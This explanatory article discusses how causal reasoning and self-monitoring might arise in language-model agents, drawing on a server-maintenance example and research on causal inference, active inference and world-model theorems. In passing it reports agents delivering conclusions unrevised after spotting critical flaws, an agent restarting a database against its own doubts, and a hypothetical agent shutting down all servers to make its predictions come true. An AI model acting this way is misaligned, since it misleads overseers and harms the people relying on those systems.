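# Emergent causal reasoning and metacognition in AI agents

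## What do causal reasoning, self-monitoring and emergence mean for an AI agent?

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model to pursue a goal over many steps. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns how to continue a text by training on an enormous amount of writing. The agent acts through tools such as a web browser or a command line, reads the results and chooses its next step. Causal reasoning and metacognition would make an agent more useful, and perhaps harder to predict. Causal reasoning is working out what affects what, and therefore what an action would change. Metacognition, a term from psychology, is monitoring one's own thinking and adjusting it in response. Engineers can try to build either ability into an agent deliberately. Either might also emerge, meaning that the whole agent has the ability although no single part does. *Agentic AI Needs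 a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) raises this possibility for both abilities.

### How an agent works

Suppose an agent looks after a company's web servers, and one night a monitoring program reports that a server is responding slowly. The scaffold, which is the ordinary code around the language model, combines the agent's instructions, some notes from earlier nights and the new report into one text and feeds it to the model. The model outputs a request to use a tool, for example to fetch the last hundred lines of the server's log. The scaffold runs the command, adds the log lines to the text and calls the model again. This time the output might be a command to restart a program, a note for the memory file or a message to the engineer on duty. This loop repeats until the model produces a closing report or the scaffold reaches its limit on steps.

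*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a "harness", another word for the scaffold. The distinction matters because the model retains nothing from one call to the next. Its long-term knowledge is in its weights, the numbers set during training, and anything else it uses must be in the text it receives. If the server agent "remembers" last Tuesday's crash, the scaffold saved a note on Tuesday and pasted it into the model's input tonight.

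Microsoft has offered an agent of this sort, Azure SRE Agent, since 2025. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping servers running. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) is a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, for such agents.

Causal reasoning starts from the difference between observing a system and changing it. The agent uses some tool calls only to observe the servers, such as fetching a log, and others to change them, such as restarting a program.

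### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels. At the level of association, we ask what we can learn about one thing from seeing another. At the level of intervention, we ask what would happen if somebody did something. At the counterfactual level, we ask what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Pearl (2018) matches these levels to seeing, doing and imagining in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*.

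Invented numbers for the servers show how much the answers can differ. Suppose the load is heavy on half the nights and light on the other half. An alert fires with probability 0.9 under heavy load and 0.1 under light load. The servers go down with probability 0.5 under heavy load and 0.1 under light load. The alert only sends a message and has no effect on the servers.

Suppose the records cover 1,000 nights. On the 500 heavy nights, the alert fires 450 times, and 225 of those nights end in an outage. On the 500 light nights, it fires 50 times, and 5 of those nights end in an outage. There are therefore 230 outages in the 500 nights with an alert, so P(outage given alert) = 0.46. The 500 nights without an alert include 25 outages under heavy load and 45 under light load, so P(outage given no alert) = 0.14. Outages are more than three times as likely on nights with an alert, and the agent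 can use this association to decide whether to wake somebody up.

It is terrible information if the agent wants to know whether to switch the alert off. To answer that, imagine an engineer who sets off the alert by hand on nights picked at random. Pearl writes such an action as do(alert), to keep it apart from merely observing that the alert is on. Half of the engineer's nights have heavy load, just like any other nights, so

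P(outage given do(alert)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30.

Silencing the alert by hand also gives a 0.30 chance of an outage, so the alert itself makes no difference. The whole gap between 0.46 and 0.14 comes from load, which is a confounder because it causes both the alert and the outages. The calculation differs from the observational case only in the weights: the chance that load is heavy rises to 0.9 when the agent sees an alert, but stays at 0.5 when somebody forces one.

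The agent could calculate the 0.30 without an experiment if its records include load. Pearl's general method is to calculate the outage rate at each level of load, then average those rates, weighting each by how common that level is overall. But the method assumes that load is the only thing influencing both alerts and outages, and Pearl points out that no amount of data can test this assumption when three variables are connected in this way. If the records contained only alerts and outages, they would look exactly the same if each alert started a diagnostic program that crashed the servers, in which case switching off the alert would prevent those crashes.

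The agent needs a causal model, which describes how variables influence each other and lets the agent compute the effects of actions. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) explains that a causal model gives the probabilities under every intervention, as well as the probabilities without intervention that an ordinary statistical model gives. To compute do(alert), one replaces the rule that normally determines the alert with the value "on" and leaves all the other rules unchanged.

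Confounding can create the appearance of an effect where there is none, and it can also make a harmful treatment look beneficial. In *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) describe an imaginary drug that 74% of takers survive, compared with 32% of those who don't take it. Doctors in the example mostly prescribe it to people who happen to have a natural resistance to the disease. If everyone took the drug, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if no one did.

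Last night the load was heavy and the servers went down. The counterfactual question is whether they would have stayed up if the load had been light.

Outages have probability 0.1 under light load, so on a night picked at random, the servers would stay up under light load with probability 0.9. The probability for last night can differ, because the servers failed, which is evidence about what kind of night it was. Nobody can rerun last night with less traffic. An experimenter can only vary the load on many other nights, and those results don't settle what would have happened last night. The table shows two ways the servers might work, assuming that nothing else influences both load and outages.

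| Kind of night | Possibility A | Possibility B |
|---|---|---|
| Servers fail whatever the load | 10% | 0% |
| Servers fail only under heavy load | 40% | 50% |
| Servers fail only under light load | 0% | 10% |
| Servers stay up whatever the load | 50% | 40% |

In both columns, outages occur on 50% of nights under heavy load and 10% under light load, so no experiment on load can distinguish the two possibilities. They differ in the probability that last night's outage would not have happened under light load. Under possibility A, that probability is 0.8, because 40 out of every 50 heavy-load outages would not have happened under light load. Under possibility B, it is 1. A risky maintenance job that runs only when traffic is low would produce possibility B.

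*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) derives limits for questions of this type. With these numbers, the lower limit is (0.5 − 0.1) / 0.5 = 0.8 and the upper limit is 1, so observation and experiment narrow the answer to that range. Finding the exact figure requires knowledge of the mechanism. If the engineers are sure that lightening the load can never cause an outage, possibility B is ruled out and the answer is 0.8.

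Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost all causal models, information from one level leaves some questions at the higher levels unanswered. "Almost all" means that a causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. Causal inference is still possible, but the missing information has to come from assumptions about how the system works, as with the engineers above.

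For a server agent, the three levels correspond to different parts of the job. Predicting tonight's outages requires association, choosing a repair requires intervention, and explaining in a report why last night's outage happened and whose fault it was requires counterfactuals. An agent could be good at predicting outages and still write worthless reports.

Pearl argued in 2018 that the learning systems of the time were stuck at association because they only fitted patterns in data. An agent with tools is in a better position, since restarting a program is a real intervention. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026), in its version of the hierarchy, matches "doing" with the multi-armed bandit, a machine-learning problem in which a program finds out which of several options works best by trying them. But an agent can act on the world without learning what its actions do. Suppose it restarts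 a program whenever load peaks. Load tends to fall after a peak anyway, so restarts will look like a cure in the agent's records. To find out whether restarts help, the agent would have to recognize that its own habit is confounding its evidence, and then either restart the program at some moments chosen without regard to load or allow for load in its calculations.

### Monitoring and control

That last step is partly metacognition. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for comparing AI systems with people, defines metacognition as a system's knowledge of its own cognitive processes and its ability to monitor and control them. The split into monitoring and control goes back to the psychologists Nelson and Narens. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) applies their two-layer account to AI agents. The lower layer does the task, which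 for the server agent means diagnosing the slow server. The upper layer tracks how the task is going (monitoring) and steps in when necessary (metacognitive control). Stepping in could mean reading another log, trying a different method, leaving the servers alone or waking the engineer.

Each half can fail while the other works. Suppose a rule in the scaffold wakes the engineer whenever the agent's confidence in its diagnosis is below 70%. One night the agent overlooks that the log and the alert use different time zones, so it blames the database for something that happened an hour earlier, reports 95% confidence and restarts the database. The rule works as intended, but monitoring fails because the agent's reported confidence is too high.

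On another night, without the rule, the agent writes in its notes that the times do not match and that the evidence for blaming the database is weak, but it restarts the database anyway. Its monitoring worked, but its control failed. Customers could not tell the two nights apart, yet the problems need different repairs. The agent needs a better way of estimating how likely it is to be wrong to avoid the time-zone mistake, and a way to make its actions depend on that estimate to avoid ignoring its own note.

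Both failures occur in real agents. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) studied agents on 100 research tasks. The most common failure was one of control, in which the agent identified a critical problem while reviewing its own work but reported its conclusion unrevised. This happened in 82.5% of analyses. The study also describes failures of monitoring, in which the agent made a claim, produced a file that contradicted it and never compared the two.

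*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tried to measure the gap between knowing one's limits and acting on them in 16 language models. Wang first tested each model's accuracy in eight subject areas to find its weak ones, then gave it tasks that combined two areas and let it answer, use a tool or pass the question on. In their weak areas, the models answered without help and got it wrong 60% of the time on average. Telling them their own scores from the first round made no significant difference. When an outside program enforced the limits for them, the rate fell to 14.3%. This drop is weaker evidence than it appears, because passing a question on never counts as a failure, so forcing models to do it more often lowers the rate almost automatically. The result from showing models their scores is more interesting, because they had the relevant information about themselves and still behaved much as before. Most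 of the 16 models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

Claims about "metacognitive" AI need care because researchers use the word loosely. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, found that the term often means only that a model reviews and revises its output. A server agent told to "double-check your diagnosis" will write a paragraph of double-checking every night. This is monitoring only if the paragraph differs when the diagnosis is wrong, and control only if the agent's next action depends on the paragraph's conclusion.

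### Two meanings of emergence

"Emergence" also has more than one meaning, and the two common ones call for different evidence.

Systems theorists call an ability emergent when a whole system has it and none of its parts has it separately. Finding out whether the alert causes outages, the earlier example, could be such an ability. The language model can suggest that load causes both, but it cannot touch a server by itself. A small script can switch the alert on and off at random, but it contains no hypotheses. The memory file only stores results. Together, they could run the experiment over a few months and get the answer. Van Duijn and colleagues give a real example from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everybody's cards except their own. They report that language models which had failed to coordinate played reasonably once the scaffold added explicit steps for reasoning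 and verification.

This definition makes it easy to claim emergence by mistake. A language model with a calculator can multiply twenty-digit numbers, but that ability isn't emergent, because the calculator can do this on its own. To claim emergence in the system sense, a researcher has to test the parts separately and show that none of them already had the ability, which is difficult. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing AI systems whole, tools included, because companies often keep the inner workings secret and the parts may be hard to separate. They accept that this credits the model with abilities its scaffold provides, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Their advice suits somebody deciding whether to use a system, but whole-system tests don't show where an ability came from.

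Machine-learning researchers more often call an ability emergent when a model develops it during training without anyone having aimed for it. Richens and Everitt have this sense in mind when they suggest, while acknowledging that the idea is speculative, that training across many different environments pushes an agent to learn a causal model, which could then help it with tasks it never trained on. If the server agent answers the question about the alert correctly because its language model picked up causal reasoning in training, the ability is emergent in the training sense but not in the system sense, since it belongs to one part of the agent.

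An ability that the language model acquired in training carries over to every agent built on it, and tests of the model alone may reveal it. If the ability instead depends on the combination of model, script and memory file, it disappears when an engineer removes the script. It can also appear for the first time when a customer adds a script, long after the developer has finished testing the model.

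Causal reasoning and metacognition raise the same three questions. The first is whether they can emerge at all, either from the interaction of simpler parts or as a by-product of training. The second is what would show that they have emerged. A correct answer about the alert might come from reasoning, or from a textbook in the training data that used the same example. Van Duijn and colleagues therefore look for two kinds of evidence besides behaviour: whether the model's internal activity encodes the relevant information, and whether changing that activity changes the answer. Some evidence of these kinds exists for language models on their own, but as of October 2026 there was almost none for agents at work. The third question is whether developers can measure these abilities well enough to strengthen them, limit them or at least know when an agent has them.

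## How might these abilities arise from interaction?

Miehling and colleagues think an agent could come to reason about causes and monitor itself through the way its parts interact with each other and with the world, even if its language model can do neither. Their position paper contains no experiments. It takes its mechanisms from research on infants, brains and human groups, which they describe as viable paths to the two abilities. They add that the process would not be automatic, because designers would have to provide the properties the mechanisms rely on.

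Under one definition, a system has functional agency if it meets three conditions. It can use information from its environment to generate actions towards an objective (action generation). It can represent how actions relate to outcomes (an outcome model). When that relationship changes, it can adjust its behaviour and still do well at its objective (adaptation). The definition concerns only the choice of means, so a system can qualify even if someone else sets all its goals.

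Each condition comes in grades. Action generation is reactive if it depends only on the latest observation, stateful if it uses a summary of what has happened so far, and epistemic if it draws on flexible knowledge and beliefs. Outcome models follow Pearl's three levels. Adaptation is contextual when the system responds to its present circumstances, parametric when it updates the rule that turns situations into actions, and reflective when it can rethink its whole approach. Miehling and colleagues grade several systems, including these four:

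| System | Action generation | Outcome model | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Reactive | None | None |
| Autonomous car | Stateful | Intervention | Contextual |
| Language model | Stateful | Association | Contextual |
| Human | Epistemic | Counterfactual | Reflective |

The thermostat does not have functional agency because it cannot adapt. If an electrician wired it backwards, so that its heating signal started the air conditioning, it would keep cooling a cold room indefinitely. The language model has a lower grade than the car for outcome models because the car can compute how steering and braking will change its position. But engineers built that ability into the car, so the car's grade is not evidence about whether such a model can emerge.

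The language model's low grade is based on studies from 2023 to early 2025. For example, Jin and colleagues reported in 2023 that models could infer causes only when the variable names and wording resembled their training data. Models have improved greatly since then, so an agent's causal reasoning may now come entirely from its language model rather than from interaction.

### Acting through several senses

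The simplest mechanism comes from developmental psychology. Smith and Gasser, in *The Development of Embodied Cognition*, defend the hypothesis that intelligence emerges as an agent senses and moves around in its environment. A baby playing with a ball sees a curved outline, feels a smooth surface and moves its hand along a circular path. These signals are correlated because they have the same cause. Without a teacher, the baby's brain can use the correlation to correct a mistake in one sense and to extract what the signals have in common, in this case roundness.

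An AI agent's tools would serve as its senses. The server agent might find timeouts in a log, rising load on a graph and a customer complaint, and combine them into a notion of overload that it can still use when the log is missing. Miehling and colleagues suggest giving agents less initial training and letting them explore more, as babies do. They point to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself.

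The comparison has a serious weakness, because the server agent's language model keeps the same weights while the agent works. A baby's brain changes as it plays with the ball, and AlphaGo Zero's weights changed as it played. Anything the server agent learns from comparing its tools has to fit into its notes, unless developers train the model again.

Agreement between tools is useful only if the tools can be wrong independently. If a log and a graph both come from a monitoring program with a faulty clock, they will agree on the wrong times. Van Duijn and colleagues note that there is little evidence so far on how tools, memory and several kinds of input affect what a language model represents.

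### From prediction errors to causal models

Miehling and colleagues use the free-energy principle, neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of the brain, to explain how causal reasoning might arise. According to the theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. When a prediction fails, the brain can revise its model of the world or act to make the world match the prediction. The second response is called active inference.

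In *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025) define variational free energy, the theory's central quantity, as complexity minus accuracy. Complexity is how far the brain's beliefs have moved from its earlier beliefs, and accuracy is how well they explain the observations. Free energy can never be lower than surprise, which is −ln P(observations) under the brain's model. An outage with a probability of 0.5 under the model has a surprise of 0.7, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6. Reducing free energy therefore favours models that make the observations probable.

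Hierarchical predictive processing is a related theory in which higher levels of the brain send predictions down and receive errors back. Miehling and colleagues argue that an agent that keeps correcting its model as its actions supply new observations will end up with a model of what causes what. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) compares an animal's prediction of its sensations with a language model's prediction of text. But Miehling and colleagues knew of no agentic system that explicitly used hierarchical predictive processing, and they describe the mechanism as hypothetical.

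A system can predict extremely well without learning the laws behind its data, so prediction alone is not enough. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting suns. The model predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

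The researchers then trained the transformer further to output the gravitational force on each planet and searched for the formula that best described its answers. By Newton's law, the force depends on both masses and falls with the square of the distance. The search produced a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples, and three of the formulas did not include distance. For a comparison model that received the true masses, velocities and positions, the search produced Newton's law every time.

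The transformer was trained only on observations, and Vafa and colleagues did not test whether one that could also push the planets would have done better. There is good reason to think acting helps, as it did for the engineer who set off the alert at random. So if this mechanism works, acting is probably the main reason, and it matters how the agent chooses its actions.

If the server agent acted only to make its predictions come true, it could shut down all the servers and then predict their behaviour perfectly. Critics of the free-energy principle similarly object that a person could avoid all surprises by sitting in a dark room. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives the usual reply, that surprise depends on what the agent expects. Animals expect to be fed and watered, so starving in a dark room would surprise them very much. This reply works for animals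 because evolution gave them suitable expectations, but engineers would have to give the server agent the expectation that the servers stay up.

The reply also doesn't explain why an agent would explore. Newer versions of active inference address this by having the agent value each action partly for how much it expects to learn. Friston and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated agent that had to discover the rule of a game. Each trial had three coloured balls, and the agent could look at only one at a time and had to choose a colour. If the centre ball was red, the correct answer was the colour of the left ball; if it was blue, the colour of the right ball; and if it was green, green.

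The agent started with 81 candidate rules. Over 64 games, it needed 19.4 trials on average to settle on one. When the researchers removed the value it placed on learning about the rules, the average rose to 28.5 trials. When they removed the value of all information, it failed to find the rule within 64 trials in about half the games.

Seeking information clearly helped. But the researchers had given the agent a working model of the game and a list of rules that included the right one. Choosing between causal hypotheses is much easier than thinking of them, which is why Friston and colleagues call their method a partial solution. The experiment also suggests that the mechanism is less simple than Miehling and colleagues believe. They consider it promising for its simplicity, since the agent only has to minimize prediction errors. Friston and colleagues derive the value of information from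 the same theory, but an agent built around a language model won't seek information this way unless it is trained or engineered to.

An agent can also misread its own actions. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, give an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from the records of an expert who always knew where the prize was, so the expert's chosen box always contains the prize. Now the model has to choose without this knowledge. It picks box 1 at random, treats the choice as if the expert had made it, and predicts a prize with certainty. It would have been just as certain about box 2. In Pearl's notation,

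P(prize given box 1) = 1, but P(prize given do(box 1)) = 0.5.

The server agent could easily make this mistake. Engineers usually restart a database because they have found something wrong with it, and a language model learns this pattern from their reports. If the agent restarts the database on a hunch, the record of that restart in its text makes a database fault seem more likely.

Ortega and colleagues prove that the agent avoids the delusion if it treats its own actions as interventions and learns only from their effects. They also show that suitable training can teach a model to do this. However, calculating the effect of an intervention requires knowing which variables influence which. In the example, this means knowing that the prize's location determined the expert's choice. An agent therefore needs some causal knowledge before it can learn causes from its own actions, and Miehling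 and colleagues don't explain where that initial knowledge would come from.

### When two signals disagree

Miehling and colleagues expect metacognition to develop from similar ingredients. Agents would make predictions, assign a confidence to each one, keep these in memory and share them with other agents. They argue that this can let a system notice its own errors without a dedicated error detector. They cite a psychological model that Fleming and Daw (2017) developed in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* for people judging, for example, whether something on a screen is moving left or right.

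The model also applies to a server agent deciding whether the database or the network is at fault. Let d = 1 if it is the database and d = −1 if it is the network, with both equally likely. The agent's decision depends on a signal, X_act, which is d plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent blames the database if X_act is above zero and the network otherwise. It will be right about 84% of the time.

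Suppose the database is at fault, but the noise lowers X_act to −0.2, so the agent blames the network. Fleming and Daw call a model first-order if the agent's confidence comes from the same signal as its decision. Here its confidence would be 60%. A first-order agent can be unsure, but its confidence can't fall below 50%, so it can't conclude that it has just made a mistake. Any signal that favoured the database would have made it blame the database.

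In a second-order model, confidence comes from another signal, X_conf, which also equals d plus noise. Suppose X_conf is 1.5 and its noise is independent of the noise in X_act. This signal favours the database by about 20 to 1. The agent's decision is evidence for the network, by about 5.3 to 1, because its decisions are right 84% of the time. Combining the two gives odds of 3.8 to 1 in favour of the database, so the agent has only 21% confidence in its decision and can detect that it has probably made an error.

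Over 1,000 decisions, this agent would make about 159 errors. Its confidence would fall below 50% for 90 of them and for 28 correct decisions. These figures assume that the two signals have independent noise. The next table shows the share of errors that the agent would catch if the noise were correlated, with a standard deviation of 1 for both signals.

| Correlation between the noise in the two signals | Errors caught |
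|---|---|
| 0 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 34% |
| 0.9 | 13% |
| 1 | 0% |

This is a problem for an agent that checks its own work. If the server agent overlooks a difference in time zones and then reads the same log again with the same language model, it will probably overlook the difference again. Fetching a new log from another machine is more promising. Fleming and Daw also describe a model in which new evidence arrives after the decision and adds to the original signal. If the new log gives a signal of 1.5, the agent's confidence that the network is to blame drops from 60% to 7%. Tools could therefore improve an agent's self-monitoring simply by providing evidence that it didn't have when it decided.

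The agent also needs to know how noisy its signals are and how strongly they are correlated. Fleming and Daw show that wrong estimates of either make the model systematically overconfident or underconfident. So even an agent without a dedicated error detector has to do a fairly demanding calculation.

The second-order model predicts that people should judge their accuracy better after acting, because their own action is a clue to information that their confidence signal missed. Two experiments in *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* found this effect. It doesn't contradict Ortega and colleagues' warning against treating one's own actions as evidence, because the choice between the boxes was a pure guess, while decisions in Fleming and Daw's model are based on evidence. To use its actions as evidence, an agent would have to keep track of which ones were guesses.

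Findings about human brains may not apply to language models, but some researchers have tested the second-order model on language models too. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, 7,227 trivia questions. They then showed the model its answers and asked whether they were correct. It marked 98% of its right answers as correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones.

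The researchers tested which measures could distinguish the errors Gemma caught from those it missed. The probabilities Gemma had given to the words of its answer scored 0.48, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The confidence it had stated earlier scored 0.74, and its internal activity just after the answer scored 0.96. Gemma therefore seems to have an evaluation signal that is partly separate from the process that produces its answers, as the second-order model requires. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), which studied when models decline to answer, describes its results only as consistent with a second-order signal, not as proof of one.

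A separate signal can still be biased. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) notes that people are often overconfident in an option because they chose it, and Gemma's approval of so many wrong answers looks similar. Gemma was better at rejecting wrong answers it had not given itself. This may be because it makes some of the same errors when checking answers as when producing them, although the substituted answers may also have been easier to recognize as wrong.

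Gemma had no tools, memory file or other agents to talk to in these tests, so its error detection is emergent in the training sense and is not evidence that interaction produces metacognition. Miehling and colleagues argue that communication would add something, because people can calibrate their confidence by comparing it with that of others. Again, this depends on the agents making independent errors. Two agents built on the same language model may misread a log in the same way, and comparing their readings would then only make them more certain.

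Engineers would also have to build the memory, the confidence estimates and the channel between the agents. A model like Gemma can already detect some errors by itself, so a researcher claiming emergence in the system sense would have to show that the whole system catches errors that its language model misses when given the same evidence.

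## Must a capable agent have learned a causal model?

The mechanisms described so far are ways an agent might acquire a causal model. Some theorists instead assume that an agent already performs well under many different conditions, and prove what it must have learned, whatever its design.

The idea goes back to the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. The theorem shows that, under strong assumptions, a controller that keeps its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, which means that it always responds to the same situation with the same action. Conant and Ashby interpret this policy as a model. People often cite the theorem as proof that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system, but Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that it proves much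 less. Even a controller that does the same thing in every situation has a deterministic policy, so a timer that restarts a program every hour would count as a model of a server if the restarts kept the server steady.

### What an agent's bets reveal

Richens and Everitt prove a stronger result about agents that keep making good decisions when their environment changes. They represent a change as a local intervention, which applies a fixed rule to the value of one variable and doesn't depend on any other variable. The rule might set the variable to a constant, add 5 to it or turn yes into no. They also allow mixtures, in which the intervention is chosen at random. Making one variable depend on another would not be local, because defining such a change requires knowing the causal structure. For example, if Y already causes X, making Y depend on X would create a loop.

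The first theorem is about an agent that knows which mixture is in force and always makes the best decision for it. An outsider who knows how the agent scores points, and sees its decisions under all the mixtures, can work out the causal model of everything that affects the score, including which variables influence which and with what probabilities.

The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that the score depends on, and that no single way of deciding is best in every environment. Without the second assumption, the agent could ignore its surroundings. Even when both assumptions hold, there are exceptions, though a task drawn at random has zero probability of being one. For example, if a variable changes how widely the results vary but never their average, it doesn't affect the best decision, so the agent doesn't need to know about it.

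A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose a company sometimes runs a backup overnight (X = 1), and its server is sometimes slow in the morning (Y = 1). Every evening an agent bets on whether the server will be slow, and scores a point if it is right. The bet has no effect on the server. When somebody forces the backup to run, the server is slow with probability 0.8. An outsider doesn't know this number and can't see the server, but can watch the agent bet.

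Under do(X = 1), the agent bets on "slow", which only tells the outsider that the probability is above 0.5. So the outsider adds a complication. With probability q, somebody forces the server to be fast, do(Y = 0), and otherwise somebody forces the backup to run as before. The server is now slow with probability 0.8 × (1 − q). "Slow" remains the better bet until this falls to 0.5, which happens at q = 0.375. The outsider tries many values of q, sees the agent switch to "fast" at 0.375, and calculates

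P(Y = 1 given do(X = 1)) = 0.5 / (1 − 0.375) = 0.8.

Next, the outsider repeats the procedure with the backup forced off. Suppose the agent now bets on "fast". The outsider then mixes in do(Y = 1) instead, and the agent switches to "slow" at q = 0.286. The server is therefore fast with probability 0.5 / (1 − 0.286) = 0.7, and slow with probability 0.3. Forcing the backup on raises the probability of a slow server from 0.3 to 0.8, so the backup affects the server. If both probabilities had been 0.8, the outsider would conclude that the backup has no effect, however often backups and slow mornings coincided in the company's records.

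The outsider can also find out how often the backup normally runs, although the agent never bets on backups. Suppose nobody interferes with the backup and the agent switches from "slow" to "fast" at q = 0.167. This means the server is slow with probability 0.6 on ordinary mornings. If nothing else influences both variables, that probability must be the average of 0.8 and 0.3 weighted by how often the backup runs, so the backup runs on 60% of nights.

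The general proof also works backwards, from the variables that directly affect the score to their causes, then to the causes of those causes. The explainer *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition that an agent that can control an outcome despite disturbances must know how the outcome's direct causes affect it, how their own causes affect them, and so on. Richens and Everitt find it surprising that watching a single decision reveals so much, including relations between variables that the agent never observes.

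No real agent always makes the best decision. The second theorem therefore allows for some regret, which is how much worse the agent does than the best possible policy. The outsider can still recover an approximate causal model, and for small regret the error grows in proportion to the regret. In the backup example, an agent allowed to lose up to 0.05 points per bet could switch anywhere between q = 0.344 and q = 0.406, so the outsider's estimate would be between 0.76 and 0.84. If the agent is allowed to lose only 0.01 points per bet, the estimate would be between 0.79 and 0.81.

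An agent can stay within this margin without learning about weak influences. For example, if the backup raised the probability of a slow server only from 0.78 to 0.8, an agent with a regret of 0.05 would not need to know that the backup had any effect. Richens and Everitt also tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables, and recovered causal models from the decisions of imperfect agents.

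Their third theorem is the converse. Anyone who has the causal model can compute the best decisions under all these changes, for any way of scoring them that depends on the same variables. If the model is slightly wrong, the regret is small. Coping with change and knowing the causal model are therefore equivalent, at least in terms of information.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. The doctor can't experiment on them by making random decisions. To assess their risks correctly from the first day, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause the symptoms. A medical AI would need the same knowledge to do this.

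### New goals in the same environment

A server agent may also have to pursue new goals while its environment stays the same. Richens and colleagues study this case in an environment with a finite number of states, where each action leads from one state to the next with fixed probabilities. The agent always sees the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. The researchers prove that an agent good at achieving goals with many steps must have learned these transition probabilities, which they call a world model.

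The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a restart fixes a recurring fault with probability 0.8. The agent has to restart the program the next ten times the fault occurs. Its first action commits it to one of two outcomes, either that at most r of the restarts work or that more than r do, and it succeeds if that outcome occurs. For r = 7, "more than r" is the better choice, with a probability of 0.68. For r = 8, its probability is only 0.38, so a perfect agent switches to "at most r". An outsider who sees where the agent switches can infer that restarts work about 80% of the time. With more restarts, this estimate becomes more precise.

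Let n be the largest number of steps in the goals, and let δ be the agent's failure rate compared with a perfect agent, so that δ = 0.1 means that it achieves each goal at least 90% as often. If the true probability of a transition is P, an outsider can recover it with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The table gives this limit for a probability of 0.8.

| Steps in the longest goals | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
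|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 101 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on 1,001-step goals must know the probability about as accurately as an agent that achieves nine tenths of it on 101-step goals. Even a poor record on long goals therefore requires a good world model.

For rare events, the limit on the error can be larger than the probability being estimated. Suppose a restart corrupts the disk once in 10,000 times. Even for 1,001 steps and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.0005, five times the probability of corruption. The agent could be very capable by this standard without knowing that restarts ever corrupt disks.

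At the other extreme, an agent that pursues only one-step goals doesn't need a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that its policy can be optimal for every such goal and still reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. To fix a fault in one step, the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work, not whether its chance of success is 80% or 8%. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) connects this result with the weakness of the good regulator theorem. A constant policy can be good enough for immediate control, but it fails when the agent has to coordinate several steps.

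Richens and colleagues also tested their method on agents that did not meet the theorem's conditions. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on records of random behaviour in it. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

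A world model of this kind contains less causal knowledge than Richens and Everitt's theorem requires. It describes what the agent's actions do, but not how two variables influence each other within a single state. Suppose a server's memory use and the length of its queue always change together. Knowing how a restart affects both is enough for the agent to plan. But if an engineer fixes the queue at a certain length, the agent also needs to know whether the queue was filling the memory or the full memory was holding up the queue. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in an old one.

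### Agents that act and only partly see

Richens and Everitt's condition that decisions must not affect the environment excludes most of what a server agent does. They expected the condition could be dropped, and *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves that it can. "Mediation" in the title means that a decision affects the score through the environment.

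An earlier workshop paper by the same researchers, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, uses the example of an agent that controls a sprinkler. The agent knows the month, which affects the chance of rain. It scores points if the grass is wet but loses some for using the sprinkler. The outsider has to start with a lot of knowledge, including the scoring rule and how the sprinkler and rain together affect the grass. The method then recovers the chance of rain in each month. The workshop version therefore assumes the direct effects of the agent's own actions rather than deriving them. For a server agent, these effects are among the most important things to know. The theorem about multi-step goals does cover them, but only for an agent that sees the complete state of its environment.

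Server agents see logs and graphs, not the complete state of a server, and language models usually choose their outputs partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem about goals to both cases. For an agent that chooses partly at random, the theorem requires a success rate of more than half the best possible one, because tossing a coin to choose between the two halves of an either-or goal always achieves at least half the best rate without any knowledge.

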